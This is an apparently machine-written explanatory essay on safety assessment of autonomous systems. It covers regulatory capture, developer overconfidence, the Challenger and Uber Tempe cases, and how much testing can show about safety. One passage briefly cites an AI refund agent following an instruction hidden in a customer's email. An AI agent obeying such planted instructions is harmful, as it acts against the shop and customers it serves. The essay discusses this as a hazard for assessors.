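# Regulatory capture and developer overconfidence in the safety assessment of autonomous systems

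## Who judges whether an autonomous system is safe

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. A safety assessment is the process of deciding whether such a system's risk of causing harm is acceptable for a stated use. The developer, the organisation that builds the system, usually does most of the assessment. A public regulator checks the work, though how thoroughly varies widely between industries.

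Judgements about whether an autonomous system is safe can go wrong in four ways. A developer may be overconfident, meaning surer of a judgement or prouder of its work than the evidence warrants. It may dismiss warnings from outsiders. It may leave downstream harm out of its assessment, meaning harm that appears after deployment and often falls on people who neither built nor chose the system. Finally, the industry's influence on its regulator may lead to policy that goes against the public interest, which is known as regulatory capture.

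### What counts as autonomous

Definitions of autonomy differ in how much human monitoring they allow. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), the report of three American workshops, describes autonomy as a system's ability to behave without direct control by a human operator. British law is stricter, because under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately, according to Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain*.

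Autonomous systems include taxis that carry passengers through a city with nobody at the wheel and automated flight controls that move an airliner's tail surfaces in response to sensor readings, as one did on the Boeing 737 MAX. They also include AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. A shop might connect an agent to its email, customer records and payment system and let it settle refund requests.

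The flight control would fail the British test because two pilots oversee it. But it acts before either pilot approves, and a human monitor may be too slow or distracted to help. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, recall the car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but failed to predict her path and did not slow down. The design relied on intervention by the driver, who was looking at her phone.

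### The steps of an assessment

A safety assessment begins by defining how the system will be used. For a driving system, this means specifying the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and times of day its makers designed it for. A driverless taxi's domain might be one city's mapped streets, day and night, except in heavy rain. A flight control system has a range of speeds and weights. The refund agent's domain would be a list of tools, accounts and sums of money, but its limits are harder to define because customers can type anything.

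The domain determines what counts as evidence. Thieme and colleagues point out that if it includes night, the cameras and other sensors have to classify objects correctly in poor light. A good record in daylight doesn't show that they can. The developer usually proposes the domain's boundary, and harms outside it can be left out of the analysis at this first step.

The assessors next list hazards. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sorts the situations to examine into nominal ones (ordinary traffic), critical ones (rare events, low sun in the camera, misuse) and component failures. It also distinguishes functional safety, which concerns malfunctions, from operational safety, which concerns harm that occurs when nothing has broken, such as when fog hides a cyclist from a working sensor. An AI agent that follows an instruction hidden in a customer's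 email is a problem of operational safety, because all its software is running as built.

A safety measure can itself create a hazard. Thieme and colleagues describe how more than half a dozen driverless taxis stopped in a San Francisco street in June 2022 and blocked it for a couple of hours, until employees moved them by hand. That September, another stopped on the streetcar tracks and delayed 140 passengers for seven minutes. Both incidents took place inside the cars' design domain and injured nobody. Stopping is the standard fallback for a driverless car in difficulty, but in these cases it caused the problem. The people delayed were not in the cars, so they are easy to overlook when listing hazards. A tram operator or a fire crew might well have thought of them, so a developer who dismisses what such outsiders report works from a less complete list of hazards.

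Each hazard then gets an estimate of severity and likelihood. In the simplest form the total risk is the sum, over all hazards, of probability times severity:

R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

The scale of use matters as much as the probability of a fault. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once in a million trips. A trial fleet making 1,000 trips a day would have this fault about once every three years, and a fleet making 100,000 a day about once every ten days.

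Engineers can estimate how likely a brake component is to fail from long failure records. New driving software has no such records, and Thieme and colleagues warn that the past behaviour of a system that keeps learning cannot be used to predict what it will do next. Assessors rely on expert judgement instead, and this is where overconfidence can most easily affect the assessment. Thieme and colleagues' summary of earlier workshops includes the remark that technical specialists are "by nature optimistic", though this is an impression from people in the field rather than a measurement.

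UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes new United Nations rules for automated driving. Manufacturers must support their claims with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads, and must show that their simulation tools are credible. The developer chooses most of the tests, runs them and keeps the results, so an optimistic team can pick easy tests without noticing.

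No amount of testing brings the risk to zero, so somebody has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable by some standard, and the standards differ. Under the European Commission's 2022 wording, a risk is unreasonable if the overall level, for occupants and other road users together, is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. The UN text requires the system to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This standard is considerably harder to meet, because actual traffic includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Britain requires both that the system meet a careful-driver standard and that roads become safer than they would otherwise have been.

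Because the EU definition refers to "overall" safety, a car that made its passengers much safer and cyclists somewhat less safe could still count as an improvement. The draft British safety principles guard against this with a duty to avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, according to the National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles*. Even the careful driver is a difficult standard to apply because people drive differently according to age, experience and country, as Thieme and colleagues observe. The nearest comparison for the refund agent is a human clerk, who works more slowly and so makes fewer mistakes before somebody notices.

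Whoever has the power to permit the system's use then decides whether to do so. Regulatory capture matters most directly at this step, although an industry can also influence the earlier choice of standards.

The last step is to monitor the system in service and revise the assessment. The UN rules require continuous monitoring, reporting and an on-board data recorder. Some relevant facts come from outside the software. Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager's Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* gives the example of an automated lorry that returns to its depot with a sensor caked in road dirt and is due out again at 5 am. If nobody cleans the sensor and the lorry then fails to detect another vehicle, investigators will ask who let it leave. Complaints and near misses also arrive at this stage, and a developer can treat them as evidence or dismiss them.

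### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It consists of a claim, an argument and evidence, along with the context in which they hold. The invented fragment below addresses the streetcar problem.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | A driverless taxi that cannot continue its trip does not come to rest on streetcar tracks. |
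| Context | Mapped streets of one city, up to 50 km/h, no snow. |
| Argument | The taxi abandons a trip for one of three reasons: a component fault, a lost connection or a situation it cannot resolve. In each case it keeps enough power, steering and sensing to roll clear of the tracks, whose position it takes from its map. |
| Evidence | Simulated faults at every track crossing; track tests with sensors switched off in turn; logs from road trials with a safety driver. |

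A critic can use the layout to look for weak points, for example by asking whether there are only three reasons. If the city lays new track and the map is a month old, the claim fails even though every piece of evidence is genuine. Topcu and colleagues argue more generally that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, and that the people who write it should state what it does not guarantee. A full safety case combines many such fragments under one top claim.

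For the refund agent, a claim might be that it never pays out more than £200 without a person's consent. The best argument would be that the payment software rejects larger sums without that consent, whatever the agent decides. The evidence would be the software's settings and a record of attempts to get round them. A claim that the agent treats customers honestly is far harder to support, because no similar barrier enforces it.

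Regulators are moving towards safety cases, in which the developer argues that its system is safe. In the session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the UN working group explains that the new rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management system and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. This suits a technology whose failures nobody can list in advance, but it makes the assessor's job harder, because the assessor must find the flaws in an argument written by the developer's best engineers.

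### Who decides under four regimes

| Regime | Who decides that the system is safe enough | When a regulator acts |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certification (US road vehicles) | The manufacturer | Mostly after sale |
| Type approval (EU and UN rules; Britain adds an authorisation) | A public authority, often with an appointed tester | Before sale and in service |
| Delegated certification (US aviation) | The regulator, partly through the manufacturer's employees | Before and during service |
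| Company frameworks (advanced AI) | The developer | Usually after release, if at all |

In the United States, vehicle manufacturers certify that their own products meet the federal safety standards, and the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), tests vehicles afterwards. NHTSA (2020) restated its position that the test procedures in the standards apply to its own compliance testing, so a manufacturer may certify a vehicle even if the agency could not run those tests on it. By late 2026, NHTSA had proposed changing the standards for gear shifting, windscreen wiping, tyre labels and brakes to fit automated vehicles, which may make individual exemptions unnecessary. Because the federal standards concern equipment, a car could meet all of them and still drive badly.

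Under type approval, an authority or its appointed tester must approve a design before sale. In the EU, national approval authorities or their technical services assess automated driving systems, working from a file that the manufacturer supplies. The file includes the manufacturer's own statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risks. An amendment in force since March 2026 removed the limit on vehicle numbers for automated valet parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

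The UN's vehicle forum voted for two texts in June 2026 because its members certify cars in different ways. Regulation 185 serves countries that recognise one another's type approvals. A parallel global technical regulation takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), so a self-certifying country can use it as well. Regulation 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because a notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026) gives governments six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected entry into force within about a month.

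In Britain, a self-driving vehicle needs authorisation as well as type approval. The transport secretary must authorise it as able to drive itself safely and legally, with particular regard to a statement of safety principles, and must then assess the fleet's performance every year, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*. That statement was still a draft in October 2026. The consultation on it had closed in September, and techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* notes that Parliament must approve the final text. The government aims to have the whole Act working in the second half of 2027. Until then, a pilot scheme allows vehicles without safety drivers under a separate set of permits, described in Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road*.

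In US aviation, the regulator and the manufacturer share the work of assessing safety. The Federal Aviation Administration authorises a manufacturer's employees to check designs and approve work on its behalf, and handles the items it considers most important itself. The agency delegates because it could not hire enough specialists to examine every drawing, but the manufacturer pays the employees who approve its work. Congress tightened the rules for delegation in 2020 after two 737 MAX crashes. As of late 2026, the agency still routinely delegates.

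Developers of advanced AI mostly judge the safety of their own systems. Under a typical framework, the company names dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for them and lists the safeguards required before release. Its staff then run the tests, and its leaders decide whether to go ahead. Twenty technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, have signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments from a 2024 summit in Seoul. As of late 2026, a general-purpose model needs no official approval before release in the United States, the EU or Britain, so a shop can use an AI agent to handle refunds without anything like a type approval.

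### The information gap

In all four regimes, most of the evidence comes from the developer. Its engineers know which tests they ran and abandoned, which faults came back after a repair, and which assumption in the safety case worries them. The regulator knows only what is in the file and what it thinks to ask about. Approval brings the developer revenue and reassures its investors, so the party that knows the system best also gains the most from approval. Stamp argues in *A Model of Proactive Regulation for Autonomous Digital Systems* that this asymmetry raises the risk of capture, and that duties fixed before a product goes on sale resist capture better than attempts to hold a company to account after an accident.

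A manufacturer that expects to be in business in ten years also has reasons to find faults early, because crashes lead to lawsuits, recalls and lost customers. Those reasons are stronger when the harm is visible and can be traced to the product. A fatal collision is hard to miss, but when a system wrongly refuses refunds to a thousand customers, there may be no one who sees all the cases.

Information capture is regulatory capture that works by controlling what the regulator knows, without bribery or threats. It can occur without deception. Engineers who believe in their system may test it where they expect it to do well and report the results in good faith, and the regulator, relying on their data, then comes to share their confidence. A company that hid its bad results could submit much the same file. To tell the two cases apart, a regulator would need access to the discarded tests and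 internal doubts, or reviewers independent enough to look for them.

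## Why developers overestimate the safety of their own systems

Psychologists have studied overconfidence for decades, mostly with quizzes and forecasts. There is less evidence on how engineers judge real structures and machines, but it also suggests overconfidence.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The trouble with overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that researchers had long called "overconfidence". Overestimation means rating one's own performance too highly. Overplacement means wrongly believing that one does better than others. Overprecision means being too certain that a belief is correct.

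Suppose a driverless car has one injury crash per million miles. A team that puts the figure at one per ten million is overestimating the car's safety. If the team also wrongly thinks the car is safer than a competitor's, it is overplacing the car. Overprecision means claiming too narrow a margin of error, such as announcing a rate between 0.1 and 0.2 crashes per million miles when the data would fit anything from zero to four. People can also be overprecise about doing badly. In an example from Moore and Healy, people feel at least 90% sure that they scored below 5 on a ten-question quiz, but 20% of them scored above 5.

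Moore and Healy report that on difficult tasks, people overestimated their own performance yet wrongly believed that they had done worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimated their performance and wrongly believed that they had done better than others. Driving safely in rare situations is difficult, so one might expect developers to overestimate how well their cars manage it. This extrapolates from laboratory tasks, though, and a company with investors to impress may well overrate itself relative to competitors too.

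Overprecision, or being too sure of one's estimates, was the most persistent of the three forms of overconfidence. In experiments described in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors*, Mannes and Moore found that the surer people were of an estimate, the less they adjusted it in response to feedback on their accuracy and to the consequences of being wrong. A development team that is too sure of its crash estimate would likewise see little reason to pay for more tests and would be less likely to revise the estimate after a near miss.

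### An embankment and the Space Shuttle

Hynes and Vanmarcke (1976) asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers to predict how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each engineer also gave a range that he thought had a 50% chance of containing the true height. When the embankment failed, its height lay outside all seven ranges.

If the ranges had been the right width and the seven judgements independent, the chance of seven misses would have been (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128. That figure overstates the evidence, because all seven engineers were judging the same embankment and one unexpected feature of the clay could have made them all wrong. But none of them had a product to launch, so experts can be overprecise without any commercial reason. Bringing in an assessor with no stake in the outcome won't correct this by itself.

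The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry, wrote in an appendix to its report that people at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew anywhere from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lower ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

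The shuttles flew 135 missions, and two ended in the loss of vehicle and crew: Challenger, and Columbia in 2003. If every flight carries the same independent chance p of a loss, the probability of exactly two losses in n flights is

P(2) = [n(n − 1)/2] × p² × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻²

For 135 flights, the term in square brackets is 135 × 134/2 = 9,045, which is the number of ways to pick two flights.

| | Managers' figure | Engineers' figure |
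|---|---|---|
| Chance of loss per flight, p | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| p² | 0.0000000001 | 0.0001 |
| (1 − p)¹³³ | 0.9987 | 0.2627 |
| Probability of exactly two losses | 0.0000009, or about 1 in a million | 0.24, or 24% |

Two losses are therefore more than 250,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. The engineers' figure of 1 in 100 may not be exactly right. The actual rate was 1 in 67.5, and the risk can't have stayed constant, since NASA changed the shuttle after each accident. But no reasonable correction for that would make the managers' estimate plausible.

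The two groups had reached their figures differently. Feynman reported that a range safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 25. The officer lowered this to roughly 1 in 100 to allow for early mistakes and the extra care taken on crewed flights. NASA managers had written that the probability of success on a crewed mission was necessarily very close to 1. Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

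### How organisations become overconfident

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a study of what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, argues that organisations often systematically underestimate risk. One reason is that different teams each know part of the danger and nobody puts the parts together. Another is that engineers can't easily imagine every way a system might behave.

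A safety case can add to developers' overconfidence. Its writers start from the claim that the system is safe and then collect support for it, which invites confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and credit evidence for what one already believes. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that analysts should set out to show that a system is unsafe, because people asked to prove safety tend to find proof. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) similarly argues that AI companies design evaluations to confirm that a product is ready to launch when they should be looking for as many failures as possible.

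In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems, the company responsible for the design, had drawn up a safety case for the fleet in the preceding years. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this and missed the fire hazard that a careful analysis should have caught.

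Small deviations can also come to seem normal. Before the Challenger accident, several shuttles had returned with hot-gas damage to the rubber O-rings that sealed their booster joints. In one case the gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius. Tests suggested a ring would hold until the erosion was three times as deep, so managers spoke of a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion meant something was happening that nobody understood. Yet each flight that returned made the damage look more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose research Kroll and colleagues draw on, called the wider process the normalisation of deviance.

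Launch deadlines add pressure to accept such reasoning. The evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that they had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they would have had to prove it was safe. A deadline can shift the burden of proof this way without anybody deciding to take a bigger risk.

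Developers can remain confident in a design even after an accident. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, severely overdosed at least six patients between 1985 and 1987, and several died. Its manufacturer had left out the mechanical interlocks that prevented overdoses on earlier models and relied on software instead. According to Leveson and Turner's 1993 reconstruction of the accidents, the company could not reproduce the fault after an overdose in Ontario, suspected a switch, and modified it. It then announced that the machine was at least 100,000 times safer. The overdoses continued because the company had not found the software errors that caused them.

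### The Uber crash in Tempe

Developers of driverless cars often rely on a person in the driver's seat to catch the software's mistakes during testing. The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe on 18 March 2018 is the best-documented failure of that arrangement. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, set out the details in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

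Shortly before 10 pm, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 45 mph when Herzberg began to push her bicycle across the road at a point with no crosswalk. The car's radar detected her first, and its lidar, a laser scanner, detected her 0.4 seconds later.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; outside the car's path |
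| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, later alternating with unknown object | Stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; collision imminent |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

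The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, which triggered a rule meant to prevent needless braking. If avoiding a collision required very hard or abrupt braking, the system waited one second so that a false alarm could clear or the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator when the wait began. After that second, the car would brake firmly only if this could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

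The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's setup switched both off whenever its driving system was in control. The two companies said that the radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and struck her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was assessing its own product and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, so the figures deserve some caution. In a separate track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety centre, a standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed considerably. By December 2018 Uber had changed its radar frequency and was running both systems together, so the conflict had been solvable.

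All this left the operator as the main protection. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before impact. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction.

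Uber had weakened this protection. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log events. It then gave both jobs to one operator, which allowed it to run more cars, and argued that a new tablet had made logging easier. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage unless somebody reported a problem. Even so, in the 11 months to February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones.

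The NTSB found that Uber's self-driving division, with more than 1,000 employees, had no safety department, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, managed safety alongside other duties. People in the company knew about the hazard that killed Herzberg. Operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and their training used motorised dummies to rehearse these encounters. But nobody had made sure that the software could handle pedestrians crossing there.

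Relying on a human backup can inflate an estimate of safety. Suppose software mishandles one hazard in 10,000 and an attentive operator catches 95% of its mistakes. Multiplying the two failure rates gives one uncaught mistake per 200,000 hazards. If the operator watches the road only two-thirds of the time, she catches about 63% of the mistakes, and the rate rises to about one per 27,000 hazards, roughly seven times higher.

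Even that figure depends on the assumption that the software's quality doesn't affect the operator's attention. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures when an automated system rarely fails, so better software can make the operator a worse backup. The operator in Tempe had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would react to a fault on the 737 MAX raised a related problem. A clerk who has approved 500 correct refunds from an AI agent probably won't read the next one very carefully.

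### The dispute over blame

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

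In *Death By Uber 4*, human-factors consultant Marc Green finds this ranking astonishing. The board had explained at length that people cannot reliably supervise automation that almost always works, yet it ranked the operator's failure to do so first among the causes. Green suspects that investigators tend to call the last event before a crash its cause and everything earlier a contributing factor. Uber had months and large resources to prevent the collision, while the operator had seconds. But Green also assigns much of the causation to Herzberg.

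Later writers have also misreported how the board divided the blame. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) state that the board declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause. The board actually named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and attributed some of the contributing factors to Uber's safety culture.

The facts support both parts of the board's account. The board estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and begin to respond, probably enough to avoid or soften the crash, though Green doubts that every normal driver would have managed it. But the predictability of the operator's inattention matters more for judging how Uber assessed its system. Uber chose to depend on continuous human attention, and it removed the second person from the car even though it had evidence that operators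 were using their phones.

The investigators did not measure what Uber's managers believed, so calling this overconfidence is an inference. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, made that inference in a concurring statement. He wrote that Uber had dropped the second operator partly because everything was going so well, and he applied the term "automation complacency" to the company as well as the operator. The test fleet had covered the route about 50,000 times by then, which may have felt like ample experience, but it had driven far too few miles to show how often such a car would kill someone.

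### Can developers assess their own systems?

Williams and Scurrell argue that self-evaluation by developers is "structurally incapable of ensuring safety". Companies profit from launching, so they limit their search for faults. Their testers are mostly technically skilled adults, who may not foresee how a child or a confused older person will use a product. Tests before release also cannot reveal harm that builds up over months of use.

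Taken literally, the claim applies to every assessor, because none can guarantee safety. A regulator would want to know how many dangers outsiders find that developers miss. Williams and Scurrell leave that comparison to future research and rely on analogies with aviation, medicines and financial auditing. The aviation analogy is weaker than they suggest. They write that the industry rejects self-attestation by manufacturers, which overlooks delegated certification in the United States. There are individual examples in AI, such as an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, but one example can't establish a detection rate.

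Their point about testing before release has little to do with who does the testing. A developer holds the usage records and could monitor a product for years, while an outsider who tests it once would also miss harms that develop slowly. They also accept that outside evaluators can come under commercial influence. The argument from incentives is stronger, and the Tempe crash partly supports it. Uber's staff knew enough to identify the hazard, so a better internal process could have caught it, but neither federal nor Arizona rules required Uber to have one.

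One better internal process is the premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and writes down the reasons. This makes it easier to voice doubts before a launch. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked people to assess a plan for handling a flu epidemic at a university. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who listed its advantages and disadvantages. But the study measured confidence, and lower confidence is an improvement only if people had too much to begin with. Experiments by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) examined the explanations people produced but did not check whether they were correct. These experiments are the source of advocates' frequent claim that imagining a failure makes people 30% better at identifying its causes.

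Comparison with past projects has better support. The range safety officer's estimate for the Shuttle relied on such a comparison and came within a factor of two of the eventual record. In forecasting tournaments on world politics, Chang and colleagues (2016) found that about an hour of training, including advice to look for comparable past cases, made forecasters 6 to 11% more accurate than untrained ones. However, those forecasters received clear and frequent feedback. A developer of a new kind of AI agent may hear about failures late, has few comparable cases, and can choose a comparison that makes the system look safe.

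A company can also change who has the authority to object. After the Tempe crash, Uber set up a safety department separate from its development and testing teams, returned to having two people in each test car, and allowed any employee to request a halt to testing. The NTSB judged that these and related changes began to address the problems it had found. Uber expected to need until 2024 to fully implement its safety management system, but agreed to sell its self-driving division in December 2020.

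## What test results can show about safety

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how much driving it would take to show that a driverless car is safe enough. Their reasoning applies to any system whose failures an assessor can count, including AI agents.

### The bound for failure-free testing

Suppose a car has a fixed chance r of causing a death in each mile, and one mile has no effect on the next. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ, which for small r is almost exactly e^(−rn). If r is high, a long clean record is unlikely. To claim with confidence C that the rate is below r, the car has to keep a clean record for so long that a car with rate r would manage it only with probability 1 − C:

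e^(−rn) = 1 − C, so n = −ln(1 − C) / r

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is very nearly 3. Kalra and Paddock took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives

n = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a higher, more recent human death rate of 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022. At that rate, the requirement falls to about 224 million miles, because a worse human record is easier to match.

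Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of passing the test of driving 275 million miles without a death. If one person dies, the car needs about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

Showing that a car is somewhat better than people takes far longer, because the tester must tell a small difference apart from luck. Suppose human drivers would cause E deaths over the test distance and the car is 20% safer, so that it causes 0.8E on average. Random variation in such a count is roughly its square root. For 95% confidence, the gap between the two has to be at least 1.645 times that variation:

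0.2E ≥ 1.645 × √(0.8E), so E ≥ 54

Human drivers cause 54 deaths in about 5 billion miles. Even over that distance, the car has only about an even chance of passing, because the number of deaths it causes is as likely to be above 80% of the human figure (about 43 deaths) as below it.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no deaths in the test | 275 million |
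| No worse than human drivers, with one death in the test | 435 million |
| 20% safer, with an even chance of passing | 5 billion |
| 20% safer, with an 80% chance of passing | 11 billion |
| 10% safer, with an even chance of passing | 22 billion |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (2016), Peter Bishop, a specialist in software reliability, replied that testers could count crashes instead. Using a graph from Kalra and Paddock's RAND report, he estimated that this would take about a million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. He argued that driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep most crashes from becoming fatal. That is a good reason to start with crashes, but crash counts are a guide to deaths only if driverless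 cars have roughly the same kinds of crash as human drivers.

### An AI agent with a clean record

Suppose the shop's refund agent handles 1,000 test requests without a failure. The same formula gives a 95% bound of 3/1,000, or 0.3%. If the agent then handles a million requests, as many as 3,000 wrong decisions would be consistent with the test result. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, the shop would need three million test requests without a failure.

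*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that sufficient testing of a complete system may be feasible where tests can run automatically or a simulation is realistic enough. Testing with simulated customers is inexpensive and avoids a 12-year wait for real ones.

The bound holds only if the runs are independent and resemble real use. If the 1,000 requests are 50 scripts repeated 20 times each, and the agent nearly always treats a script the same way, the developer has something closer to 50 tests, and the bound rises to about 6%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives a related result for driving software, where an assessor needs more testing when failures come one after another than when the same number are spread out. Polite scripted requests, however many there are, will not show what the agent does when a customer tries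 to trick it.

### Why the real uncertainty is larger

The formula assumes that one unchanging system operates in unchanging conditions. Developers update their software while they test it, so strictly speaking the count should restart with each version. A version that has driven 10 million miles without a death has a 95% upper bound of 30 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 27 times the human rate. Almost no developers restart the count. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, pools the mileage of all its versions because smaller samples would support weaker conclusions. Pooling is sensible if updates rarely make the car worse, but the pooled mileage cannot confirm that assumption about Waymo's engineering.

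A safety record from one place may not carry over to another. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets in cities that get little snow. The cars it covers can also ask remote staff for advice, so the results may not apply if a company cuts back on that staff.

The choice of comparison group can make an autonomous fleet look more dangerous or safer than it is. In 2022 the United States had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, since most crashes involve more than one. A fleet's record counts crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the figure of 1.9 makes the fleet look about 1.8 times worse than it is. But the human average includes old cars without modern safety equipment, which makes it easier to beat.

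### How much prior belief a claim needs

Assessors normally know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian inference combines that prior belief with the test results, but it usually requires a probability distribution over all possible failure rates. Nobody has such detailed beliefs about a new car, so assessors have to invent some of the details. When testing produces few or no failures, those invented details can determine the conclusion.

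Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, and the method finds the distribution consistent with them that is least favourable to the safety claim. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended the method from equipment such as nuclear protection systems, where testers expect no failures, to driverless cars, which will have some.

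Say an assessor has confidence θ, before any road testing, that the car's death rate is no higher than ε, a very low rate that the engineers aimed for. She wants to claim that the rate is below p, the human rate. After n miles without a death, the least favourable case puts all of θ at exactly ε and the rest of her belief just above p, where the car is unacceptable but as hard as possible to tell from an acceptable one. Her confidence in the claim is then at least

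θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

Setting this equal to C and solving for n gives

n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε)

Take p as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, ε as a rate 100 times lower, and C as 95%.

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than people | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

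The calculation can also be run backwards to find how confident an assessor must be before testing. To reach 95% confidence after 50 million death-free miles, she must start at about 92%, so the driving adds very little to what she already believed.

The assessor might base that belief on simulation, on a formal check of a simple backup system that stops the car, or on the later record of similar systems that passed similar checks. These are reasonable sources of evidence, but it is hard to justify 90% confidence from them that a new kind of car is 100 times safer than human drivers. A developer's overconfidence can also enter the calculation through this belief. If NASA's managers had started from their estimate of a 1 in 100,000 chance of shuttle failure, the method would have required no test flights. The method does make the assessor state the belief as a number, which critics can then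 challenge.

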